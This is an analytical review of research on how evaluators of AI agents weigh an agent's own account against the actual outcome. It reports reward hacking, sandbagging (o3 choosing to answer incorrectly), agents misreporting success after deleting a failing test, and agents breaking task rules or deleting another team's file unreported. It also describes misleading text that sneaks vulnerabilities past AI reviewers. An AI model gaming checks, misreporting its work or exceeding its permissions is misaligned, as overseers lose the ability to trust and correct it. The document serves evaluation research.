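Flags on the vulnerable files often named something other than the actual vulnerability. Under neutral instructions, only 42.4% of Sonnet 4.5's flags named the right one, compared with 58.5% after the assurance. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Sonnet correctly identified the vulnerability in about 41% of the files under neutral instructions and 44% after the assurance. For Opus the figures are 52% and 55%. So for these two models, the assurance seems to have mainly removed flags that named some other problem, though a few of those problems may have been real. The same can't be said of GPT-4o-mini, which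 named the right vulnerability in only 8 of the 247 files after the assurance.

A weaker hint that the code was secure lowered detection rates by less than two percentage points for four of the six models, but by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini and 54 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku also flagged fewer vulnerable files when the instructions hinted that the code might be *vulnerable*, so the wording seems to have affected its verdicts in ways that are hard to predict.

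All of these assurances were in the reviewer's instructions, which come from whoever is running the review. A pull request description comes from the party under review, so a sensible reviewer would trust it less. We therefore can't infer from the table how much an agent's own description would shift a verdict.

In a separate experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues showed that deliberately misleading text around a change can get known vulnerabilities past commercial AI reviewers. Removing the text restored detection in every case where the text had caused the miss. Deleting the pull request description alone was enough in 16 of 32 cases. Most of the rest also required removing the commit message and code comments, so hiding only the description does not blind the reviewer. The researchers tested this only on harmful changes, so the same blinding might also make the reviewers reject more good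 ones.

### Comments inside the code

Comments are easy to overlook when blinding an evaluator because they are part of the code being judged. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took human-written solutions to programming problems, 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each of five languages, and deleted all the original comments. They then made changes that did not affect what the programs did and asked LLM judges whether each program was correct.

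One change added the words "correct code" at the top. For Python programs, this raised the share of wrong solutions that GPT-4o passed from 37% to 49%, and the share of correct ones from 85% to 92%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the shares rose from 19% to 35% and from 64% to 83%. The label made both judges more lenient but no worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, as measured by *d′*, which rose slightly from 1.36 to 1.44 for GPT-4o and from 1.23 to 1.34 for Claude.

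Comments that described the wrong task had the opposite effect. With them, GPT-4o passed only 61% of the correct Python programs and 18% of the wrong ones, apparently because it compared the code with the comment as well as with the actual task. An agent's good code could fail for the same reason if the comment above it is outdated. Removing comments would therefore prevent some wrong rejections as well as some wrong approvals.

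Removing meaningful variable names is a worse idea. When Moon and colleagues replaced them with random strings of letters, GPT-4o passed 45% of the wrong Python programs, up from 37%, apparently because it no longer had the names to guide it.

These judges are all at least two generations old. Newer ones may be harder to sway with a bare label, since simply claiming that harmful changes were correct did not reliably help them with the commercial tools that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested. Moon and colleagues also did not test the original programmers' comments, some of which might have helped.

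### Evaluators that choose between patches

Developers often have an agent attempt the same problem many times and use an evaluator to pick the best patch. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning about agents' accounts in this setting. They ran a coding agent 26 times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports with hidden tests. They also trained a model to predict, without running any code, whether a patch would pass those tests. To find out which evidence the model used, they trained further versions with parts of the input missing.

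| What the evaluator read | Correct verdicts | Problems where it picked a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory, apparently without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

For 64.4% of the problems, at least one of the 26 patches was correct, so a perfect evaluator would have scored 64.4% in the last column.

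Jain and colleagues concluded that evaluators of this kind rely heavily on the agent's thoughts when they should be judging the patch. They also examined the evaluator's attention weights, which control how much each piece of text contributes to a model's output. In one failed run that the evaluator judged successful, the two passages with the highest weights were the agent's assurances, including "Great! The fix works."

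One run is weak evidence of a general habit, and the table supports a milder criticism than the conclusion makes. The evaluator did rely on the trajectory, but it did better with the trajectory than without it. Removing the whole trajectory lowered correct verdicts by 3.8 points and correct picks by 5.2 points, while removing only the thoughts lowered them by 3.0 and 1.4 points. The agent's actions and the tool results therefore seem to have been more useful than the thoughts for choosing between patches. An evaluator blinded to the thoughts would still have been slightly worse on both measures.

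The same team built a second evaluator that relied on tests written by another agent. It picked a correct patch for 43.7% of problems. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of its tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one, and a few tests passed bad patches while failing good ones. Combining the tests with the evaluator that read the trajectory raised the figure to 51.0%. The two methods seem to have made up for some of each other's weaknesses. Tests provide direct evidence of what the code does but often leave patches tied, and the trajectory evaluator's finer-grained scores can break those ties.

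Later researchers drew opposite lessons from *R2E-Gym*. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) cited *R2E-Gym*'s warning and withheld the trajectory from every evaluator they compared. In their own method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist of what a good fix should do before it sees any patch. Some items check that the patch doesn't weaken existing tests, because weakened tests would let bad code pass. GPT-5 then marks each patch against the list.

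With 16 patches per problem from Qwen3-Coder-30B, the checklist led to a correct choice for 54.2% of problems, compared with 50.2% when GPT-5 judged the patches directly and 49.0% with tests written by Claude. Random choice would have been right for 39.6%, and perfect choice for 65.6%. Having Claude write the checklist without access to the repository lowered the result by 1.4 points, and by 4.0 points for patches from a weaker agent. An evaluator can evidently do well without the agent's account if it has another way to learn about the code.

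*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) kept the full trajectory and trained its evaluator on about 100,000 trajectories, compared with *R2E-Gym*'s 3,321. The evaluator could also read much longer runs than earlier evaluators could. With their limit of about 32,000 tokens, it could have scored only 12.5% of the runs. By picking from 32 attempts, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate from 67.0% to 74.6%.

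Much of the improvement was in calibration. On runs by a smaller agent, the new evaluator's AUROC was 0.783, barely above the 0.776 of an older evaluator called SWE-Gym. But its calibration error, the average gap between its scores and the actual rate of success, was 0.051, compared with 0.223 for SWE-Gym. This fits the earlier argument that an agent's account does less harm when the evaluator has learned from known results how reliable such accounts are.

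Neither project settles whether blinding helps. All the evaluators in the checklist study were blind to the trajectory, and Shum and colleagues didn't test a version without the agent's thoughts. The two projects' success rates can't be compared because the agents were different. The ablation in *R2E-Gym* is still the more direct evidence, and it slightly favors showing the thoughts, at least for agents that have no reason to try to sway the evaluator.

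### Bugs and deliberate choices

Suppose a shop's agent edits the refund function to refuse refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A reviewer with only the diff can't tell whether the agent has broken refunds for older orders or carried out a new policy. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for code review, argues for including the pull request description and the original problem report because, without them, a model "cannot grasp the intent behind a change" and its review will be superficial.

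In a survey by Pirouzkhah and colleagues, 60% of the 57 programmers who gave usable answers rated descriptions of code changes as very or extremely important, often because they help a reviewer understand the change. The team also analyzed about 80,000 pull requests from before 2020. The odds that maintainers accepted a request were 12% to 21% higher when its description explained the code, but no higher when it stated the purpose. This doesn't show that explanations improve reviewers' judgment, because careful programmers may write both better explanations and better code, and maintainers sometimes accept code that is wrong.

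*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that involved no deception. Two models judged 492 short AI-written programs, of which 258 were wrong, with and without a statement of the problem each program was meant to solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 63.9% of the time with the statement and 55.6% without it, which is little better than the 52.4% a judge would get by rejecting every program. GPT-4o also did better with the statement, reaching 68.5%. Even with the statement, though, it was far too strict on a separate set of 164 good reference solutions, accepting only 42% of them.

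This result is good evidence for giving evaluators the task, which most evaluators of agents already have, but weak evidence for giving them the agent's description. Cihan and colleagues suggest that pull request descriptions can serve the same purpose as a problem statement, but an agent's description sets out what the agent believes it did rather than what the code should do. If the agent misunderstood the task, its description will usually match its mistaken code, and the evaluator will need the original request to see the error.

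An evaluator who can see the original request can often tell whether a change is a bug or a deliberate choice. If the shop asked for a 90-day limit, the evaluator doesn't need the agent to explain it. A note saying that the limit was deliberate would explain the edit if the shop had asked for something else, but it wouldn't justify it. On a human team, the author of a change may have the authority to make such a decision, and a reviewer may reasonably defer to it, but an agent working on someone else's request usually has less authority.

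The agent's description is most useful when the request leaves a choice open, such as where to send a gift-card refund. A statement like "Refunds go to the store balance" points the evaluator to a specific behavior it can check. Descriptions also tend to include the agent's verdict on its own work, such as "tested and working". A developer can remove these verdicts and keep the statements about what the code does.

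Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, describe RETRACE, a system in which a model reads a patch without the original bug report and infers what problem the patch seems to solve. The model can consult the trajectory for context, but where the agent's stated intention conflicts with the code, it goes by the code. A second step compares the inferred problem with the real one and sends the agent back to revise the patch if they differ. In the invented refund example, a model that ignored the false comment might infer that the edit was meant to make gift-card orders report success without a refund, which is not what the customer asked for.

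RETRACE raised the number of problems that an agent built on GPT-5 mini solved from 281 to 316 out of 500. When the model instead reviewed its own patch against the bug report, with a similar computing budget, the number fell to 274. With a different agent program and 120 of the problems, however, ordinary self-review raised the number solved from 45 to 64, compared with 68 for RETRACE, so most of that gain came from taking any second look. On another test with 120 problems, the blind reading alone raised the number solved from 60 to 68, as did a different step that reconstructed the agent's reasoning from the bug report and the trajectory, without the patch. Using both steps and then comparing the two results raised it to 73. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they counted problems solved, not bad patches passed.

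## What does an evaluator miss when it sees only the outcome?

An evaluator that ignores the agent's account has to rely on the result, which can also mislead. Suppose a shop's refund function refuses an order because the customer has already had three refunds that month, so the agent writes a refund straight into the database. The customer gets the money and the record is in the right place, so a check of the database passes the run, but anyone who read the trajectory would notice that the agent had bypassed the shop's protection against fraud.

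Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect real cases of this kind. Agents have found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, copied bug fixes from a later version of the same code, and edited the evaluation program to report success. They conclude that nobody should trust an agent's score without examining the logs of its instructions, trajectory and grading.

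### Cheating that passes the check

*Reward hacking* means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents do this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

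An outcome check might catch some of this cheating. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. A check that measured only free space would pass this run, but one that also looked for the other team's file would fail it without using the trajectory. Some cheating also happens in runs that fail anyway, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that this does little to inflate a score. The tracker therefore shows that some current agents cheat a great deal, but not how often they pass an outcome check by cheating.

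An evaluator that lets one cheat through can lead other agents to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, and 34% even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

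Benchmark designers can make some cheating visible in the outcome. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can tell when an agent has used one. Efroni does this because people and LLM judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheats. The method suits an evaluator that shouldn't read the agent's account, but it detects only the use of loopholes that someone thought to plant. Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks in general have the same limit, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

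### Luck and unsound methods

*DetourBench* (2026) compares the number of steps an agent takes with the fewest needed to solve the task. In one experiment with 40 problems, agents could open a "point-in-time view" of the records they were searching. The view was always available, but the researchers ran each problem with and without a sentence mentioning it.

With the sentence, Claude Opus 4.8 opened the view in 77% of runs and solved the problem in 85%. Without it, the model opened the view in only 2% of runs but solved the problem in 42%, so it got the right answer without the view in at least 40% of runs. It also read an average of 4.2 irrelevant provisions per run without the sentence, compared with 1.0 with it. A grader that sees only the outcome would give the same mark to a correct answer whether the model reached it directly or by a roundabout route.

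The outcomes suggest that not many of these successes were lucky. Each model tried every problem three times, and Opus solved 40% of the problems on all three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 42% chance of success, that figure would be about 7%. Opus reliably solved some problems and failed on the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar success rate per run, 38%, but solved only 8% of the problems all three times, close to the 5% expected from the same calculation. An evaluator can therefore detect a good deal of luck by having the agent repeat the task, without reading any trajectory.

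Repeating a test can't show whether a reliable method is sound. An agent that always picks the first search result will keep succeeding as long as the first result is the right one. How much this matters depends on what the evaluation is for. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that only outcomes count in the real world, and reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, which the outcome alone may not reveal. Their reply is convincing for benchmarks but less so for a customer who needs one refund, because a correct refund is just as good if the agent worked clumsily.

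### Methods the task forbade

Some tasks rule out certain methods, but the result may be identical whether or not the agent used them. In a typical hacking exercise, for example, the agent must retrieve a secret string, which is the same however the agent obtained it.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for violations of this kind in its cybersecurity tests. It counted an agent as cheating if the agent went outside the permitted scope or took an explicitly prohibited action. All five frontier models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI found the violations with an LLM monitor that read each agent's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may have missed some, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

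The models were sometimes frank in their reasoning during these runs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but decided that exceptions were acceptable. The models were less forthcoming when AISI asked them afterwards about what they had done, calling it wrong less than half the time. Questioning an agent after a run is therefore a poor substitute for reading the log.

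### Tests that are too narrow

A code change can pass every test and still not be good enough to merge. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

That estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness. METR also showed them some of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. The agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so current agents working with a reviewer might do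 better.

Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported bug.

METR's result is a serious criticism of tests, but it doesn't support showing evaluators the agent's account. The maintainers found these faults by reviewing the patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Both their review and the tests evaluated the product, but the review applied a stricter standard.

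### Checks that reject good work

Automatic checks also reject valid work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to check whether other agents' solutions were valid. They ran each program on a hidden set of valid and invalid solutions to 222 tasks. The programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones.

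GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with a recall of 67.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%. If 60 of an agent's 100 runs had succeeded, an evaluator with those rates would pass about 40 of the successes and 2 of the failures. It would put the success rate at about 43%, 17 points too low.

One of Astra's programs, which checked the work of a bank's customer-service agent, rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of allowed tools left out a harmless look-up that the task permitted. Astra had written a trial solution to test the program, but that solution left out the same look-up, and Astra submitted the program without ever seeing it accept a valid solution. Programs like this, which rejected every solution to a task, produced 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections in the records of nine models. A developer could catch them by testing each program on a solution known to be right.

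Checks in published benchmarks also have faults. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and discarded 45 because the benchmarks' own checks were defective. In 35 of those 45, the check counted skipped tests as passes. Coding tests in particular can be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a project's pull requests were written to validate one specific change, so they can reject other acceptable solutions. But METR found little sign of this problem in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

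Kirgis and colleagues used logs to examine the airline tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed: nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average chance of an agent succeeding at a task five times in a row was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the sound ones.

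Those two averages imply that the agents managed this only about 1.6% of the time on the flawed tasks. The researchers had begun by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing the flawed ones they found was bound to raise the score. The flaws still seem real, since the team checked each one by hand.

The LLM judges that helped with this search read the full log and the expected answer, but the researchers hid the benchmark's verdict from them. This kept the judges from just agreeing with the grade they were supposed to question. The search shows that a benchmark's designers can use logs to repair a check and then go back to grading on outcomes alone.

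### Evidence found only in the reasoning

Occasionally the crucial evidence is only in the agent's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's model o3, reasoning that it might be penalized for performing too well on physics questions, wrote, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". The answers alone would have looked like honest mistakes.

Reading an agent's reasoning also helps a monitor catch ordinary cheating. In an early experiment, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitor caught more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) also found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions.

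An agent's reasoning can be more honest than its report. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent assigned to convert a set of tests wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but it reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green check mark. Hiding both the reasoning and the report from an evaluator would have removed the admission along with the false claim. In this case, the evaluator could still have found the deletion in a diff.

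This is consistent with the experiments in which reasoning led judges to pass more failures. Those judges were deciding whether the work was right, and plausible reasoning counted in its favor. A monitor looking for misconduct searches the same text for admissions. An agent has little reason to invent an admission, so an admission deserves a lot of weight. A lack of admissions deserves much less, because a model can learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts, as one did in Google's accidental training run.

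It is unclear how long reasoning will remain this useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rated reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it included everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models did well, though the method doesn't test models that are trying to evade detection. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that reasoning could become less informative because of training or new designs in which models think in streams of numbers instead of words. Some decline may have begun, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased systems.

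### Hiding part of the record and putting it back

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how much evaluators depend on the record of a run. They had seven models judge each of about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, first with the full record and then with part of it replaced by a marker. The agent's work and the correct verdict stayed the same.

They hid evidence in three ways, each modeled on something that happens in real systems. They showed several tool calls and their results as one combined operation, presented a stretch of work as a job delegated to another agent, or removed the early history and kept only the recent steps. The table shows what happened to verdicts that had been correct with the full record.

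| What the evaluator could no longer see | Correct verdicts lost | Changed to a wrong verdict | Changed to no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps inside a combined operation | 31.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Steps in delegated work | 30.9% | 13.2% | 17.7% |
| Early history | 20.3% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

Many of the lost verdicts were abstentions, which are often the right response to missing evidence. A developer can send an undecided case to a person, whereas a wrong verdict may go unnoticed. Whether evaluators abstained or gave a wrong verdict depended mainly on their instructions. When a combined operation hid the individual steps, evaluators that simply gave a verdict got 15.8% of the previously correct cases wrong and left 0.7% undecided. Evaluators that first had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient got 10.6% wrong and left 24.0% undecided, so they lost more than twice as many correct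 verdicts in total.

On the two benchmarks with a clear distinction between good and bad runs, hiding the steps made evaluators pass many more bad runs, which is the error blinding is supposed to prevent. Evaluators that gave only a verdict changed 41.3% of their correct rejections into passes, but only 6.6% of their correct passes into rejections. Many of the bad runs contained an unsafe or unauthorized action, and an evaluator that can't see the action has little reason to fail the run.

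When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden part of the record, the evaluators recovered 85.5% of the verdicts they had lost without it, but 5.2% of the verdicts they had kept became wrong or disappeared. The restored evidence doesn't account for all of the recovery. In a smaller test with two of the models and two of the benchmarks, the researchers asked again without restoring anything, and 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts came back. Some of the original verdicts were probably lucky guesses too, since several evaluators did little better than chance on one of the benchmarks even with the full record.

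The smaller test also suggests which details matter. Restoring only the sequence and names of the actions and tools brought back 34% to 54% of the lost verdicts. Restoring everything, including what the agent had asked each tool to do and what the tool returned, brought back 74% to 83%. The evaluators evidently needed to know which order the agent had called the refund function on and what had happened, not just that it had called the function.

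The researchers never removed only the agent's prose, so their results don't show how much it helped apart from the actions. *R2E-Gym* comes closer to showing this. In its coding experiment, removing the whole trajectory worsened the evaluator's choice of patches more than removing only the agent's thoughts did. Together, the two studies suggest that the actions and tool results provide most of the record's value for judging success.

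The agent's reasoning is less useful for that purpose, though judges of web agents had lower recall without it. It is more useful for deciding whether the agent cheated or meant to fail. The case for showing the final report is the weakest. The report helps when it admits a problem, but an evaluator could have found the deleted test, the bypassed fraud rule and the other team's missing file without it. Outcome-only grading misses a great deal, and most of what it misses is a reason to show evaluators what the agent did. A developer can do that while still hiding what the agent claims to have achieved.

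## Should one evaluator see both the account and the result?

If the trajectory and the environment state each contain evidence that the other lacks, the simplest plan is to give one evaluator both. But an evaluator that has read the agent's account may make less effort to check it. Setia and colleagues tested this by varying what the judge could see while keeping the judge model and the definition of harm fixed.

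The researchers compared three judges. The trajectory judge read the task and the agent's record of the run (the trajectory) in a single call. The state-only judge, their blinded verifier, had read-only tools but no trajectory. The joint judge had both the tools and the trajectory. The researchers mainly asked the judges whether the agent had caused harm, for instance by stealing a file. On one test set, they also asked whether the agent had completed its task.

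### Three sets of runs

Two of the test sets used live environments, where a program could establish what had happened. In the first, an agent with command-line access to a computer was told to do things like copy private files or record keystrokes. A program with administrator access, separate from the judges' tools, then inspected the machine and confirmed harm in 44 of 45 runs. In the second, an agent used a web browser, and the harms included stealing passwords and payment-card details. Another program searched everywhere the browser or website stored data and confirmed harm in 22 of 75 runs. The other 53 were failed attacks and harmless tasks.

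The third set, OS-Harm, has 150 recordings of an agent operating a desktop computer. In some, the user asks for something harmful; in some, a document or web page contains planted instructions; and in others, the agent may do damage by mistake. Human annotators labeled 61 runs harmful. They worked from the trajectory, so they may have missed harm that it didn't show.

OS-Harm's state-only judge had no live machine to inspect, so it read recordings of every screen and the files as they were before the run. It couldn't see the agent's reasoning or code, but it could follow the run from screen to screen, so it was blinded much less than a judge that grades only the outcome.

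The table shows how many harms each judge found when using a DeepSeek model. The last column counts a harm as found if either the trajectory judge or the state-only judge reported it.

| Test set | Real harms | Trajectory judge | State-only judge | Joint judge | Either separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 44 | 30 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 47 |
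| All | 127 | 76 | 99 | 102 | 109 |

The joint judge missed more harms than the state-only judge only in the browser, where it missed two and the state-only judge missed one. On OS-Harm it missed 19 and the state-only judge missed 22. On the command-line runs it missed three and gave no verdict on a fourth, while the state-only judge missed five. The paper's abstract therefore overgeneralizes when it says that the joint judge "gets more false negatives than the state-only judge".

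The researchers also ran about half of OS-Harm with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the 73 runs that every judge completed, the joint judge missed 7 of 30 harms and the state-only judge missed 12. All these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that reading the trajectory makes a judge with tools miss more.

### Two separate verdicts

The case for separate judges is better than the case for one judge who sees both the account and the result. Of the 127 harms, both judges found 66, the state-only judge alone found 33, the trajectory judge alone found 10, and neither found 18.

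The state-only judge did especially well in the browser because a click, unlike a typed command, doesn't reveal its effect. In one run the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed an ordinary edit, and only the stored data showed the swap. On OS-Harm, by contrast, the trajectory judge alone found eight harms in which the agent had followed a harmful instruction but left the computer unchanged.

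Detecting some harms takes both kinds of evidence. In one command-line run, the agent deleted documents. The state-only judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, and the trajectory judge saw the deletion but didn't report harm. The joint judge, which saw both kinds of evidence, did report it. It also caught a keystroke recorder that both separate judges missed; the recorder had not yet taken effect when the state-only judge looked. A joint judge can combine two inconclusive clues, but combining the separate judges' verdicts can't recover a harm that neither reported.

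Flagging a run when either judge reports harm always finds at least as many harms as one judge alone, but it also keeps every false alarm from both. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms in 86 harmless runs, the state-only judge 14, and the combination 15. Compared with the trajectory judge alone, the combination found six more harms and raised nine more false alarms.

On OS-Harm, the combination was slightly worse than the trajectory judge alone at telling harmful runs from harmless ones (*d′* of 1.7 against 1.9). It caught more harm there mostly because it had a lower threshold for reporting it. This comparison may understate the combination's value, because the annotators who labeled those nine runs harmless had worked from the trajectory, and the state-only judge could have been right about some of them. In the two live environments, neither separate judge raised a false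 alarm, so combining them caught the extra harms without adding false alarms. However, the state-only judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless browser runs.

Disagreement between the judges also helps identify runs that a person should review. On OS-Harm, the judges agreed on 123 of 147 runs, and 15% of those shared verdicts were wrong. On the other 24, the judge that reported harm was right 14 times, which is close to chance. A developer could accept the shared verdicts and send those 24 runs to a person, but couldn't identify them from a single joint verdict.

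### Did the task succeed?

The judges on OS-Harm also said whether the agent had completed its task, and an appendix to the paper compares their answers with the human annotations. This comparison concerns inflated success rather than missed harm, so it bears more directly on whether an agent's account makes failed work pass.

| Judge model | What it could see | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed |
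|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Trajectory | 3 of 101 | 26 of 49 |
| DeepSeek | State only | 10 of 98 | 34 of 49 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 1 of 101 | 30 of 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Trajectory | 16 of 101 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | State only | 8 of 44 | 21 of 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | Both | 8 of 43 | 27 of 31 |

With DeepSeek, grading from the state alone wrongly passed 10 failures, while grading from both the state and the trajectory wrongly passed one. Recall fell from 69% to 61%, but *d′* rose from 1.8 to 2.6, so the change wasn't just due to a stricter threshold. With GPT-4.1, adding the trajectory left false passes at eight and raised recall from 68% to 87%, so *d′* rose from 1.4 to 2.0.

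The judges were not all scored on exactly the same runs. This hardly matters for DeepSeek, where the only difference is three failed runs on which the state-only judge gave no verdict. The GPT-4.1 state-only and joint judges covered only about half the runs, so their results are less certain. Still, both models were better at recognizing success when they saw the agent's reasoning and code as well as the screens. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning and how much from the code.

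A developer who needs only the average success rate might still prefer the blinded judge. The agent completed about a third of its tasks. DeepSeek's state-only verdicts gave a rate of 30%, because the failures it passed offset many of the successes it rejected, while its joint verdicts gave 21%. GPT-4.1's state-only verdicts were also closer to the true rate than its joint verdicts, which overstated it by about five points. Individual verdicts were more accurate when the judge saw both kinds of evidence, and that accuracy matters more when the developer uses each verdict to decide whether to accept a piece of work.

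### More narration, and a claim of authority

Setia and colleagues ran another experiment in which they kept the harm the same and changed the wording around it. In two tasks, an agent copied private files to another folder, using the same command every time. Its instructions asked for anything from a one-line confirmation to a short report stating that the operation had "completed as specified". In the final version, the instructions also opened with a long statement that the work was authorized and that the agent should not question it. Each version had six runs, three for each task.

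The trajectory judge caught 3 of 6 harms when the agent wrote a one-line confirmation and 4 of 6 when it wrote the report, so extra narration did not make the judge more lenient. When the authorization statement came with the request for a report, the judge caught 1 of 6. Neither change was statistically significant (*p* = 1.00 and 0.24), and the drop from 4 to 1 came entirely from one task, where the judge went from catching all three harms to catching none.

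The judge's explanations in the two live environments suggest the same conclusion. For 52% of the harms it missed, the judge wrote that the agent had acted as instructed, and for 35% it described the operation as routine. Each of these justifications appeared in at most one of its 35 correct reports of harm. These figures come from a keyword search of what the judge wrote, so they don't show what caused its verdicts.

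An authorization statement comes from whoever wrote the task, so removing the agent's account would leave it in place. The experiment also didn't test false claims, because the agent's reports were true as far as they went. (In a separate trial, the agent refused to confirm a deletion that hadn't happened.) The results are therefore compatible with the finding that rewriting a web agent's reasoning to include invented progress misleads its judges.

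The joint judge could read the same authorization statement and reports, and it caught the harm in all 30 runs, as the state-only judge did. The harms were easy to confirm because the copied files were in a folder that the instructions named. That is a reason to let an evaluator inspect the state, which doesn't require hiding the account.

### Why the joint judge checked less

On OS-Harm, the joint judge averaged 7.4 evidence-gathering calls per run and the state-only judge averaged 18.5, a difference far too consistent to be chance. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge with an account of what happened "stops going to look". If they are right, this is a serious problem, because a developer who gives a judge tools expects it to use them.

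The two judges had slightly different tools, however. The state-only judge's tool returned a description of a single screen, so the judge often had to compare several screens to work out what the agent had done. The joint judge's tool could return the agent's reasoning, its code and the screen together, so that judge could find out what happened at a step from one call.

The judges' instructions also differed. Both were generally advised to go and look rather than infer anything from gaps in the agent's account, but only the state-only judge was told to "judge from what happened, not from any account of it". The joint judge, which had an account, was not warned about relying on it.

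The comparison is fairer in the live environments than on OS-Harm, because both judges had the same tools there. The joint judge took about a quarter fewer steps than the state-only judge per browser run (7.3 against 9.8), and 5.0 against 5.8 on the command line. On OS-Harm, the joint judge made almost 50% fewer total calls (12.6 against 24.1). Reading the trajectory probably reduces checking, but by much less than the OS-Harm figures suggest.

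Some of the calls that the joint judge didn't make may have been unnecessary. In the browser, the state-only judge got stuck repeating the same call in 18 of 75 runs, and the joint judge did so in 14. An evaluator that has the location of a file the agent saved can also open it without searching. On OS-Harm, the joint judge missed slightly fewer harms with far fewer calls, and it judged task completion better.

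The agent's account may have made the evaluation worse in at least one case, a browser run where the state-only judge found the damage but the joint judge reported none. One case isn't enough to establish a pattern, especially since the researchers didn't repeat the judgments to see how much they varied.

### When looking isn't enough

Setia and colleagues cite *AJ-Bench* as a reason to worry about the drop in calls, because its judges did better when they were allowed more turns. But a turn limit stops a judge that would have kept looking, which is different from a judge stopping on its own.

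*AJ-Bench* gave judges the agent's trajectory, with or without access to the live environment. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 30% of good file-handling runs without access and 9% with it, but passed about half of the failed runs either way. On database tasks, it passed 70% of failed runs without access and 57% with it. Access therefore mainly helped this judge recognize good work.

On the file and database tasks, about half of its remaining mistakes came from misreading what a tool returned, and around 40% came from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. Only 5% to 6% came from not making a tool call it needed.

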